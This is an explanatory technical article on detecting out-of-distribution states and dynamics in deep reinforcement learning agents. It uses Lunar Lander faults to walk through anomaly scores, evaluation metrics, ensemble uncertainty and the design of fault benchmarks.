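# Detecting novel states and dynamics in deep reinforcement learning agents

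## What does it mean for a trained agent to meet something new?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent chooses an action, its environment changes, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the action worked. Over many rounds, the agent learns to choose actions that earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Engineers usually train these agents in a simulator or under controlled conditions, then run them elsewhere, where sensors fail, parts wear out and the physics may differ slightly from the simulator's. Novelty detection, which most of the literature calls out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, means recognising while the agent is running that conditions have changed from those in training. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for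 Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that could park itself at the roadside if it could reliably detect such a change.

### The lander

*Lunar Lander*, a small simulation from the open-source library Gymnasium, is a standard test environment that illustrates most of the vocabulary. A craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to settle on a pad. At every time step the agent receives the state, which consists of eight numbers: the horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, the tilt, the rate at which the tilt is changing, and two flags for whether each leg touches the ground. The agent can then do nothing or fire the left, main or right engine. The reward goes up as the craft nears the pad, slows down and levels out, and each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each step of main-engine thrust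 subtracts 0.3 points. A safe landing adds 100, a crash subtracts 100, and an episode counts as a solution if its total is at least 200.

A Markov decision process (MDP) formalizes this arrangement. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, and the transition dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. Many definitions add a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the lander, the simulator's physics, including gravity, mass and thrust, determines $P$. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the trained function that maps the state to an action. A trajectory is the ordered record of states, actions and rewards from one complete run.

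How often does each state turn up? That depends on the policy as well as on the physics. An untrained lander tumbles and sees every angle, while a good one will spend most of its time nearly upright. The state visitation distribution captures this. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) has a plain definition for episodes of $T$ steps:

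$$p_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_\pi^t(s)$$

Here $p_\pi^t(s)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. If we run the policy many times, then pick a run and a step within it at random, the state at that step is a draw from $p_\pi$. (Another common version, used for example in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), gives early steps more weight.) The definition extends to transitions. The probability of a transition is the probability that the agent is in the starting state, times the probability that the policy picks that action there, times the probability that the dynamics then lead to that next state.

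After training, the policy, which is the middle factor, normally stays fixed. Novelty can then enter through the first factor, as unfamiliar states, or through the last, as unfamiliar consequences of familiar actions. It can also enter between the environment and the policy, if the policy receives incorrect observations.

### A tilt, a sensor and an engine

Suppose a hard shove tilts the craft to 70 degrees, when it never tilted past 20 in training. The physics has not changed, so someone who knew the equations of motion could predict every next state correctly, but the policy has no experience of flying from that angle. A detector that only checks whether transitions go as predicted may miss this case, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*.

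Now suppose the craft is flying level but its tilt sensor is stuck showing a lean to the left. The policy tries to correct the lean and tilts the craft to the right. Real sensor errors often persist like this. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera lens, which distorts successive readings in the same way. They call such faults sensory anomalies and changes in the dynamics semantic anomalies.

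An engine fault is hard to detect because the states and actions can each look normal when their combination is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the craft is falling at a speed of 0.50 and fires its main engine. In training, one step of thrust would have slowed it to 0.46, but now it slows to 0.42. Both speeds and the action are ordinary, and only the combination is abnormal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors, includes roughly this fault. On steps where the policy calls for the main engine, it multiplies the change in the state by a constant, up to 2.5 at full severity, and it leaves all other steps unchanged. Of the nine faults tested on the lander, this is the one on which the suite's eight detectors performed worst.

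These cases overlap because the agent's actions affect its later inputs. An engine that produces too much thrust will soon send the craft to heights and angles it never reached in training. A detector that checks single states may well raise an alarm eventually, but perhaps too late to prevent most of the damage.

It is hard to say how large a difference must be to count as new, for example whether a tilt of 21 degrees is new to an agent whose steepest tilt in training was 20. Mittag and colleagues define an OOD condition as any departure from training in any part of the loop, which sets no minimum size. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found the same problem with image classifiers and concluded that only the training data themselves are unambiguously in-distribution. Experimenters mostly avoid this problem by switching on a fault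 at a known step, the onset, and labelling every later step anomalous.

### Why the policy gives no warning

A typical lander policy is a network that takes in eight numbers and outputs an estimated value for each of four actions. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. Because one action always has the highest value, the agent still acts when the lander is tilted 70 degrees or a sensor is dead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) describes the equivalent problem in classifiers, where the model "will not refuse to predict, but will fail the task undetected". The problem is worse for an agent, because a mistaken burn also determines the state in which it must make its next decision.

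The reward is also a poor warning, because its largest single penalty comes when the agent crashes. Outside a simulator, there may be nothing that computes a reward.

### Scores, thresholds and metrics

A detector is separate software that runs alongside the policy. It computes an anomaly score for each state, transition or short window of time, where higher means more unusual, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A very crude score for the lander would be the number of standard deviations between its tilt and the training average. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 5 degrees, a tilt of 70 degrees scores 14. A landing with the overpowered engine would at first score like an ordinary one.

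Developers normally fit both parts on clean runs, meaning runs without faults, because nobody can collect examples of every fault in advance. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues used 30 clean episodes per policy to fit each detector and a separate 20 to set the threshold. For most detectors, the threshold was the 95th percentile of the clean scores, so 5% of clean steps lie above it by construction. A clean 500-step episode would therefore have about 25 steps with false alarms.

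Three metrics are common in evaluations of detectors. In an invented example, a detector gives four clean steps scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four faulty steps scores of 4, 6, 7 and 8.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous item scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. There are 16 ways to pair a faulty score with a clean one, and the faulty score is higher in all but one, where the faulty score is 4 and the clean score is 5. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94. A detector that guesses at random would get 0.5.

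The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of normal items flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. With only four faulty scores, catching 95% means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop to 4. The clean score of 5 is then flagged too, which makes the rate one in four. The same eight scores give an AUROC of 0.94, which looks excellent despite the 25% false-alarm rate.

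Detection delay is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm. If the engine fault begins at step 166 and the alarm comes at step 190, the delay is 24. When no alarm comes, OOD-RL-Bench records the remaining steps as the delay, 334 in a 500-step episode, so an average delay mixes slow detections with missed ones.

A detector can have a short delay and still be useless. One that fired at random on 5% of steps would "detect" every fault after roughly 20 steps while carrying no information. The results for the main-engine fault show a similar problem. The fastest detector took 146 steps on average and had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. The detector with the best AUROC, 0.64, had an average delay of 334 steps, meaning it almost never fired. This was partly because the experimenters had set its threshold at the highest score seen in held-out clean data.

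The choice of clean steps used for the normal scores also matters, because many scores rise gradually during an episode even without a fault. Careful studies therefore use a matched-time comparison, which takes the clean score from the same time step of a twin episode without the fault.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many novelty scores are designed to measure how uncertain a network's prediction is. Researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. For a lander trained in gusty weather but not at steep tilts, uncertainty about the exact effect of the next gust is aleatoric, while uncertainty about what happens at 70 degrees of tilt is epistemic. A novelty detector should respond only to epistemic uncertainty, because otherwise it would raise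 false alarms whenever the weather is gusty.

The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the agent measures. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two in classifiers, notes that extra measurements can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. In Gymnasium's lander, for example, the optional wind is computed by a fixed formula from the time step and a random offset. Neither is among the eight numbers in the state, so the wind looks random to the policy. If both were added to the state, the agent could reduce that uncertainty by learning.

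The usual way to estimate the epistemic part is an ensemble, several networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five. Each network $m$ starts from different random weights, sees the data in a different order, and outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for its prediction. The combined mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the five means, and their formula for the combined variance rearranges to

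$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2$$

where $M$ is the number of networks. The first term is the noise that the networks expect on average, an estimate of the aleatoric part. The second is their disagreement, which stands in for the epistemic part. Suppose that in a familiar state the five means are 0.30, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.30. At an unfamiliar tilt they might be 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.3 both times, but the disagreement term grows from 0.00004 to 0.116. Where there are data, training pulls the networks together; elsewhere nothing forces them to agree.

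Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, applied the idea to networks that predict an environment's next state. They also used five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. They warned that the variance a single network predicts is arbitrary on out-of-distribution inputs, which is why one network with an uncertainty output is not enough.

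Disagreement misses cases like the engine, though, because five networks that receive a familiar state and a familiar action will agree about the next state. They will all be wrong, and only comparing their predictions with what the craft actually does next can reveal the error.

A more basic objection comes from Young (2026), who proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the textbook definition fails in some cases. In his construction, every training example comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. No amount of data from the first region gives any information about the hidden bit, but a single example from the second reveals it. Similarly, a million more upright landings may teach the lander's network very little about a tilt of 70 degrees. Young also shows that ensemble disagreement depends on the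 training procedure. It can shrink to zero while real uncertainty remains, or reflect little more than the scale of the random starting weights. The paper is a single-author preprint and its proofs concern idealised training regimes, but they do establish that disagreement is only a proxy for ignorance. Only experiments can settle whether the proxy still ranks strange states above familiar ones often enough to be useful. Researchers also disagree about what it is a proxy for. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, finds definitions of epistemic uncertainty that contradict one another.

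### Novelty and failure

People install novelty detectors because they worry that the lander will crash, but novelty and crashing are different properties. A lander that has never leaned past 20 degrees may recover easily from 25, and it may still land gently with a slightly overpowered engine. A policy can also fail in familiar conditions. The policy that Mittag and colleagues trained for OOD-RL-Bench averages about 230 points, which is consistent with some bad landings from ordinary starts.

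For image classifiers, Guérin and colleagues separate OOD detection from what they call out-of-model-scope detection, which means finding the inputs that the model gets wrong. In one of their examples, brightening a set of photographs cuts a classifier's accuracy from about 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejects all the brightened images discards four correct answers for every error it stops, while a monitor that accepts everything resembling the training data misses the classifier's errors on those inputs. Guérin and colleagues conclude that monitors should be judged on the errors they catch. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), also about classifiers, reports that OOD methods are poorly suited to finding failures.

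Robotics work still sometimes treats the two as the same. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares a learned model's predictions with what the robot then experiences. It explicitly assumes that the policy is uncertain wherever the model's error is high, because both learned from the same data. This is a reasonable first assumption, but predicting the next state and choosing a good action are different skills, so the model and the policy may fail in different situations even when they share training data.

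The remedy that Guérin and colleagues propose is also harder to apply to agents. We can judge an image label immediately, but the merit of a single engine burn usually depends on the burns that follow, and a crash at step 400 may result from a choice at step 250. Benchmarks such as OOD-RL-Bench therefore score alarms against the onset of the fault. An alarm after the onset counts as a success even if the landing is safe, and a crash in a run without a fault does not count as a miss.

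## Why do novelty detectors built for classifiers work poorly on agents?

Much of the research on novelty detection in deep learning concerns image classifiers. Many of the methods need only a trained network and a supply of ordinary inputs, so researchers can apply them to a policy, using states instead of photographs as inputs. This sometimes works, but it often fails because of how an agent's data arise, and a better novelty score of the same type would not fix most of those failures.

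### How a classifier detector scores an image

A classifier gives every class a probability, and the probabilities sum to one. The simplest detectors look at the top one. An image with 0.97 for "cat" passes as familiar, while an image whose top probability is 0.40 looks strange. A close relative, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes as one of the simplest scores, is the entropy of all $K$ probabilities:

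$$H(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(y_i \mid x)\,\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. Both scores are weak because networks can be overconfident on unfamiliar images. According to the overview in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), this led researchers to other signals inside the network.

One of these is distance. The developer records the network's internal features, a vector $z$, for many training images, computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance:

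$$g(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average of the training data, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The classifier version uses a separate mean for each class. Other detectors use the distance to the nearest training examples, or estimate how dense the training data are around the image.

All of these detectors take one input, return one number, and treat each input as independent of the others, which is reasonable for unrelated photographs.

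### Several actions can be right

A photograph of a cat has one right label, so a classifier that splits its probability between "cat" and "dog" is probably unsure which is right. But a policy may split its probability between two actions because both are good. For example, when the lander is high above the pad and falling slowly, firing the main engine now or one step later may lead to almost the same landing. A well-trained policy could give "fire" and "wait" 0.5 each, the highest possible entropy for two options, in a state that occurred thousands of times in training. The same network might put 0.99 on one engine at a tilt of 70 degrees.

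High output uncertainty can even be a sign that a state is familiar. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that output a mean and a spread for a continuous action, such as a torque. Since several actions can lead to similar outcomes, the spread stays above zero after training has converged, and the paper treats a larger spread as a sign of a more familiar state. An entropy detector from image classification would instead treat a larger spread as a sign of novelty. In robotics, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) criticises an earlier detector for a similar reason, as it tends to report high uncertainty when a policy settles on one of several ways to do a task.

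The definitions of novelty used for classifiers also depend on labels. They distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the labels, such as when photographs show an animal that is not on the list of classes. Nasvytis and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning data have no label space, so they instead distinguish changes in observations from changes in dynamics.

One workaround is to use the actions as labels. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) groups states by the action the policy chose, fits a Gaussian to the network's features in each group, and scores a new state by its distance to the closest group. On the lander, though, the "do nothing" group would include both coasting far above the pad and resting on the ground, and a single Gaussian may fit that mixture badly. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) uses rewards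 instead. In one version of its detector, a state counts as normal only if its reward or progress at least matches what an expert controller achieved at the same time step. This gives the detector something like a correct answer to compare against, but it requires a measurable reward and an expert controller.

Three uncertainty methods already used on images had mixed results in an early test on trained agents, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021). One method was an ensemble. The other two run a single network repeatedly on the same input, switching off random parts each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. On CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, the best AUROC was 0.993, for a pole four times its normal length. On Pendulum, where the action is a continuous torque, the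 three methods' best AUROCs were only 0.62 to 0.73, even though the changes included gravity at five times its normal strength. In the most successful Pendulum run, the uncertainty also rose above the alarm threshold midway through a normal episode.

These are the best scores over many modified environments, so typical scores were presumably lower. The two tasks also used different learning algorithms, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the continuous action.

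### One alarm in a hundred steps

Using actions as labels has one attractive property. If the features really are Gaussian, the distances follow a known distribution (the chi-squared), and an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate per state. A rate of 1% sounds strict, and for a photo collection it would be, since a person could look at the one image in a hundred that the detector flags. For an agent, the rate that matters is usually the rate per episode. If the steps of a 500-step episode were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

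$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

If every alarm switches the lander to an emergency routine, 99% of healthy flights end that way. Limiting false alarms to 1% of episodes would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 steps. Twenty clean episodes contain only 10,000 steps, far too few to set a threshold for that rate.

The steps are not independent, of course. The lander's height at one step is nearly its height at the next, and an anomaly score computed from the height inherits this. Suppose the correlation between consecutive scores is $\rho$ and fades geometrically over longer gaps. For the purpose of estimating an average, $n$ such scores are worth about

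$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.95$, the 500 steps of an episode are worth $500 \times 0.05/1.95$, or about 13.

This makes thresholds unreliable, because the clean data contain much less information than their volume suggests. By the same formula, the 10,000 steps from twenty episodes contain about as much information as 256 independent steps. The formula applies to averages. The loss is smaller when estimating the share of scores above a high threshold, but it is still large. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean steps may flag noticeably more or fewer once the agent is in use.

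Correlation also makes false alarms come in bursts. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a 500-step episode has five false alarms on average, regardless of correlation. But when scores are correlated, a detector may raise no alarms for several episodes and then raise one at each of twenty consecutive steps. The 99% figure therefore overstates the share of episodes with a false alarm. Using 13 independent steps instead gives 12%, but this is no more trustworthy, because the formula behind the 13 concerns the average score, while a false alarm depends on the highest. The only safe way to find the real rate is to run the detector on whole clean episodes and count how many contain an alarm.

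*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates several detectors by adding up the scores over each clean trajectory and setting the threshold at a chosen quantile of the totals, so the error rate is per trajectory. For detectors that compare each observation with stored ones, it compares each trajectory only with the others. Otherwise, the closest match would often be the preceding frame of the same trajectory, and because nearby frames are correlated, the clean scores would be far too low. With this calibration, twenty episodes give only twenty totals, which are too few to verify a 1% false-alarm rate.

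Detector scores also drift within an episode even when nothing is wrong, so a single threshold for all steps is too strict in one phase and too lax in another. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free landings "anomalous", five of their eight detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, separated the two parts with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68. In their later study, they calibrated their own detector separately for each time step, and it raised the alarm about 16 steps earlier on average than with pooled calibration.

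Judging each step alone also discards evidence. A lasting fault such as the smudged lens may shift each reading only slightly, so the detector needs to notice that the shift persists. Nasvytis and colleagues criticize earlier detectors for agents for basing alarms only on the current step's score. Most earlier tests would not have exposed this problem because they added independent noise at every step.

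### The policy chooses its own data

A fault can stay completely hidden because the lander's actions shape its later inputs. If the left engine has died but the policy never fires it during a descent, every state and transition is the same as it would be for a healthy lander. No score computed from those states and transitions can reveal the fault, even if the detector was designed for agents. The fault starts to matter when the lander has to fire that engine, for example to correct for a gust near the ground.

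The same feedback can push the agent further and further from the states it saw in training. According to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, recent robot policies can often cope with a brief departure from familiar states, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to compound the policy's action errors until it can't recover. This drift helps a detector that checks one state at a time, but only after a delay. In one OOD-RL-Bench fault, the engine control sticks and repeats an old command whatever the policy outputs, so the craft soon reaches positions it never reached in training. Mittag and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance detected this fault with an AUROC of 0.889, but took 32 steps on average to raise the alarm.

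Detecting a hidden fault requires actions chosen to expose it. *GalilAI* (Sontakke, Iota and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that has learned to land an aircraft in crosswinds and then loses an engine. The agent might attribute the odd readings to a strong crosswind and increase the fuel flow, which could be disastrous. An experienced pilot might instead yaw the aircraft from side to side and conclude from the sluggish response that an engine has failed.

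GalilAI assumes that training covered many environments in which some physical properties varied and others stayed fixed. For example, an agent might have practised lifting blocks of many masses, always with a healthy motor. If it now fails to lift a block, the cause may be a heavy block, which is within its experience, or a broken motor, which is new. GalilAI distinguishes these cases in two stages.

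It first collects the training environments that look most like the new one, here those with heavy blocks. This group, called the belief set, contains the environments whose learned summaries lie within a fixed distance of the new one's.

It then searches for a sequence of actions that splits these environments, together with the new one, into two clusters that are as distinct as possible. Each environment yields a recording $o$ of what the agent observed during the sequence, and $d$ measures the distance between two recordings. For clusters $C_1$ and $C_2$, the search maximises

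$$\min_{o \in C_1,\; o' \in C_2} d(o, o') \;-\; \max_{o,\,o'' \in C_1} d(o, o'') \;-\; \max_{o',\,o''' \in C_2} d(o', o''')$$

The first term is the gap between the clusters, and the other two are the widths of the clusters. GalilAI declares a shift when the new environment ends up in a cluster of its own. If the new block is just heavy, it behaves like the other heavy blocks under any sequence, so there is no clean split, but if the motor is broken, some sequence will separate the new environment from the rest.

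Sontakke and colleagues tested this in two simulators, with ten random seeds for each combination of properties. In CausalWorld, a three-fingered robot handled blocks whose mass or size had varied in training. GalilAI raised no false alarms there and detected every change in how often the robot received sensor readings, but it detected changes in motor damping and block mass reliably only when they were large.

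The other tests used simulated walking and hopping robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Wind was easy to detect on one robot, the half-cheetah. Changes of 20% in body mass mostly went undetected on two of the three robots. Gravity was the hardest property, and detection became reliable only when gravity was far from the normal 9.8 m/s². The experiments the agents devised often made physical sense. To measure gravity independently of its own mass, an agent let itself fall, which is the reason for the name. Agents used their bodies as sails to detect wind.

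For comparison, Sontakke and colleagues trained ensembles to predict the dynamics of the old and new environments and measured how far the predictions diverged. This method did clearly worse, missing changes or raising many false alarms, but it was a simple baseline they built themselves.

GalilAI classifies a whole environment and, unlike a runtime alarm, does not identify the step at which something broke. Its search also has to run many action sequences in the new environment and repeat them in the stored training environments. This is feasible in a simulator. On a real aircraft with a dead engine, each trial is risky, and even the pilot's gentle yaw is sensible only with enough altitude.

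### When only the transitions change

Even a score on single states that overcame the three difficulties so far would miss one class of changes. For example, suppose a system has two states, A and B, and at each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A normal record looks like AAAAAAAABBBBBBBBBBBAAAA. After a fault, the probability of staying drops to 0.1, and the record looks more like ABABABBABABA.

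By symmetry, the system spends half its time in A and half in B, both before and after the fault. A detector that scores single states therefore has the same score distribution in both conditions, whatever scores it assigns to A and B, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A larger network or more clean data would not help, because a single state contains no information about the fault.

The transitions contain plenty. Under the fault, a switch has probability 0.9 where it used to have 0.1, so a switch makes the fault nine times as likely relative to normal operation. A stay makes it nine times less likely. Statisticians measure such evidence with the logarithm of the ratio, in units called nats, and $\ln 9$ is about 2.20. After the fault, nine transitions in ten are switches, so the average evidence per transition is

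$$0.9 \ln 9 - 0.1 \ln 9 = 0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}$$

Five transitions give 8.8 nats of evidence on average, or odds of more than 6,000 to 1 if both conditions start out equally likely. Even a detector that scores a switch as 1 and a stay as 0 would reach an AUROC of 0.90 on single transitions.

Delayed observations are a realistic counterpart. If the lander's readings arrive five steps late, each reading is still an ordinary lander state, but it no longer matches the action recorded with it. In matched-time comparisons by Mittag and colleagues, two scores computed from single states, Mahalanobis distance and a density estimate, had AUROCs of 0.504 and 0.509. The error of a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action had an AUROC of 0.688. They also tested Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that the agent has to swing upwards, with every change in the state multiplied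 by a constant. There, the single-state scores had AUROCs of 0.537 and 0.554, compared with 0.868 for the prediction error.

The delay test puts single-state scores at some disadvantage, because the experimenters inserted the delay into recordings of healthy flights. In a live flight, the policy would react to the stale readings, probably overcorrect, and might well put the craft into states that look unusual on their own. But the Acrobot fault ran live, and the two scores were still close to chance.

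### Where single-input scores work

These detectors can work well on gross sensor faults. In one OOD-RL-Bench fault, the readings abruptly shift by up to two standard deviations and become more scattered. Mittag and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.997 for the density estimate and 0.981 for Mahalanobis distance, and both detected the fault at the step where it began. Performance also depends on the task. Across four faults on a simulated humanoid, three of which were corrupted readings, they measured AUROCs of 0.959 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.981 for an ensemble of prediction models. On Acrobot, the figures were 0.645 and 0.904. Mahalanobis distance also takes well under a microsecond to compute, so there is little reason not to run it alongside a slower detector.

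Recent control systems do use such scores. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance on a learned summary of a physical system's readings and uses it to choose between the learned policy and a second controller. *InFeR* (2025) reports that, for robots that navigate by camera, detectors built into the policy outperformed separate ones based on density or reconstruction. This suggests that generic detectors work poorly partly because they react to visual novelty that doesn't matter for the task, though the evidence comes from the winning method's own developers.

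How much these weaknesses matter also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* uses Mahalanobis distance to decide when to switch from a fast policy to slower planning. In the version that counts every visited state as normal, the default threshold is the median score on held-out episodes, so about half of all ordinary steps raise an alarm. That rate would be unacceptable for a detector that grounds an aircraft, but here a false alarm only uses some extra computing time.

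## What kinds of change can a deployed agent meet, and how do benchmarks imitate them?

So far the lander has had a stuck tilt sensor, an overpowered engine, a dead engine and late readings. These faults enter the loop between agent and environment at different points, and where a fault enters largely determines which records contain any evidence of it. The evidence also depends on timing, so one corrupted reading looks very different in the records from a slowly failing sensor.

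### Where a change enters the loop

Observation faults corrupt what the policy reads but leave the craft and its physics unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) imitates four of them: random noise on a reading, a sensor that outputs only zero, a sensor that multiplies every reading by a constant, and noise that slowly grows. Attackers can also corrupt observations. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the paper on grouping states by action, considers adversarial observations in Atari games alongside random errors.

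Action faults alter a command after the policy has chosen it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) imitates them by multiplying the command by a constant, adding a fixed offset or adding noise. The record usually contains the command but not what the motors did with it, so an action fault looks like a change in the physics. Danesh and Fern even simulate a physical change, wind on the lander, with an action fault that turns a share of the sideways commands into "do nothing" and strengthens those that push in the wind's direction.

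Changes in the dynamics alter how the environment responds to an action that the motors carried out correctly. Typical examples are changes in gravity, the mass of a limb or the length of a pole. New objects and rules also count, such as a door that now needs a different key.

A change in the reward or the goal may not show up in the states or transitions. If someone moves the landing pad but the position readings still refer to the old spot, the lander will land smoothly where the pad used to be. According to Haider and colleagues, one early study of OOD detection moved the lander's pad. A reward signal could reveal the mistake, but Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that realistic tests should assume no reward signal is available after deployment, because computing it may require human supervision or costly monitoring equipment.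 Experiments with abnormal rewards are correspondingly rare. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes some, including tests on a simulated robot arm. After 10,000 normal steps, either the reward or the agent's own behaviour is abnormal at every step.

Episodes can also start in states where no training episode started, for instance with the lander already tilted at 70 degrees. The lander and its sensors still work correctly. Haider and colleagues include the distribution of starting states in their definition of a decision process, but none of their five disturbances changes that distribution.

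Other agents are the last source of change. Müller and colleagues mention people walking on the road, a car driving in the wrong direction and drivers whose habits have changed. To a self-driving car, other drivers are part of the environment, so their new habits appear as new transition dynamics. Unlike gravity, other drivers react to what the car does. Müller and colleagues suggest that a second reinforcement learning agent could eventually generate the anomalies in a test.

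One event may cause several kinds of change. In an example by Nasvytis and colleagues, a self-driving car trained in normal weather drives into a hailstorm. The ice distorts the camera images, which is an observation fault, and makes the road slippery, which changes the dynamics.

### When it starts and how it develops

Suppose the lander's tilt sensor reports the true tilt plus an error $b_t$ at step $t$. A momentary fault makes $b_t$ nonzero for a step or two. A sustained fault makes it jump to a fixed value at the onset $t_0$ and stay there, while a gradual fault makes it grow, for instance as $b_t = k\,(t - t_0)$. In a correlated fault, $b_t$ varies at random but stays close to $b_{t-1}$, so the errors drift in one direction for a while instead of cancelling out. Changes in the dynamics can follow the same patterns. A gust causes a momentary change, a broken engine part a sustained one,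 wear a gradual one, and changeable weather a correlated one.

Most benchmarks use sustained faults. Danesh and Fern, like Haider and colleagues, start a fault at a random step and leave it on until the episode ends, so we can learn little from their results about momentary faults. Nasvytis and colleagues built environments in which noise is present throughout and only its correlation over time changes when the anomaly starts. OOD-RL-Bench, by Mittag and colleagues, divides its faults into observation, temporal, distributional, action and dynamics faults, a list that mixes where a fault enters with how it unfolds.

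How a fault changes over time can matter as much as which part of the loop it affects. Haider and colleagues rebuilt Danesh and Fern's four sensor faults and tested their own detector on them in seven environments. Its AUROC was at least 0.99 in every environment for plain Gaussian noise, but for slowly growing noise it was 0.57 in CartPole and 0.65 on the half-cheetah. Growing noise also harmed the policies least, so its weaker effect probably explains part of the gap.

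Müller and colleagues consider changes that continue to develop during deployment a central challenge for future detectors. They distinguish passive changes, which happen whatever the agent does, from active ones, which the agent causes. In one of their examples, someone has moved a shelf and the agent drives over it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent. The agent's action has turned a small anomaly, the moved shelf, into several larger, unplanned ones. An anomaly in a photo collection can't grow like this, which is a good reason to treat anomalies in sequential decisions differently. This growth also makes the onset ambiguous, since it could be the moment when someone moved the shelf, when the agent hit it, or when the goods blocked the way. Benchmarks don't have this ambiguity because the experimenter sets the onset.

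### What should count as out-of-distribution?

Haider and colleagues define OOD narrowly. They write $\Gamma$ for a change that turns the training process $\mathcal{M}_A$ into an altered one, $\Gamma(\mathcal{M}_A)$. Transitions from the altered process are OOD if the change is semantic, which for them means that it shifts the transition function. They count action faults as semantic because actions help determine the next state. They exclude sensor noise, which they regard as a well-understood problem for which existing signal-processing methods mostly suffice.

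Nasvytis and colleagues object that this leaves no useful name for sensor faults, the subject of much of the earlier work on agents. They therefore use the term generalised OOD detection to cover both sensory anomalies, which affect observations, and semantic anomalies, which affect the dynamics. Another reason to group them is that the car in the hailstorm meets both at once, and ideally one detector would notice both.

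Both groups separate observations from dynamics in the same way, so their differences so far are mostly in terminology. They disagree in substance about how large a change has to be.

Müller and colleagues approach the problem through contexts. A context $c$ is a hidden setting, such as the weather or the strength of gravity, that fixes the environment's states and transition dynamics, and it may change in the middle of an episode. Someone divides all possible contexts into normal and anomalous ones. The detector's task is to find a density $p$ that ranks them correctly:

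$$p(c) > p(c') \quad \text{for every } c \in C_{\text{normal}} \text{ and } c' \in C_{\text{anomalous}}$$

The detector never observes the context $c$, so it has to infer from what happens whether that context is familiar.

Now suppose that gravity becomes 1% stronger and the lander's average score doesn't change. Is this OOD?

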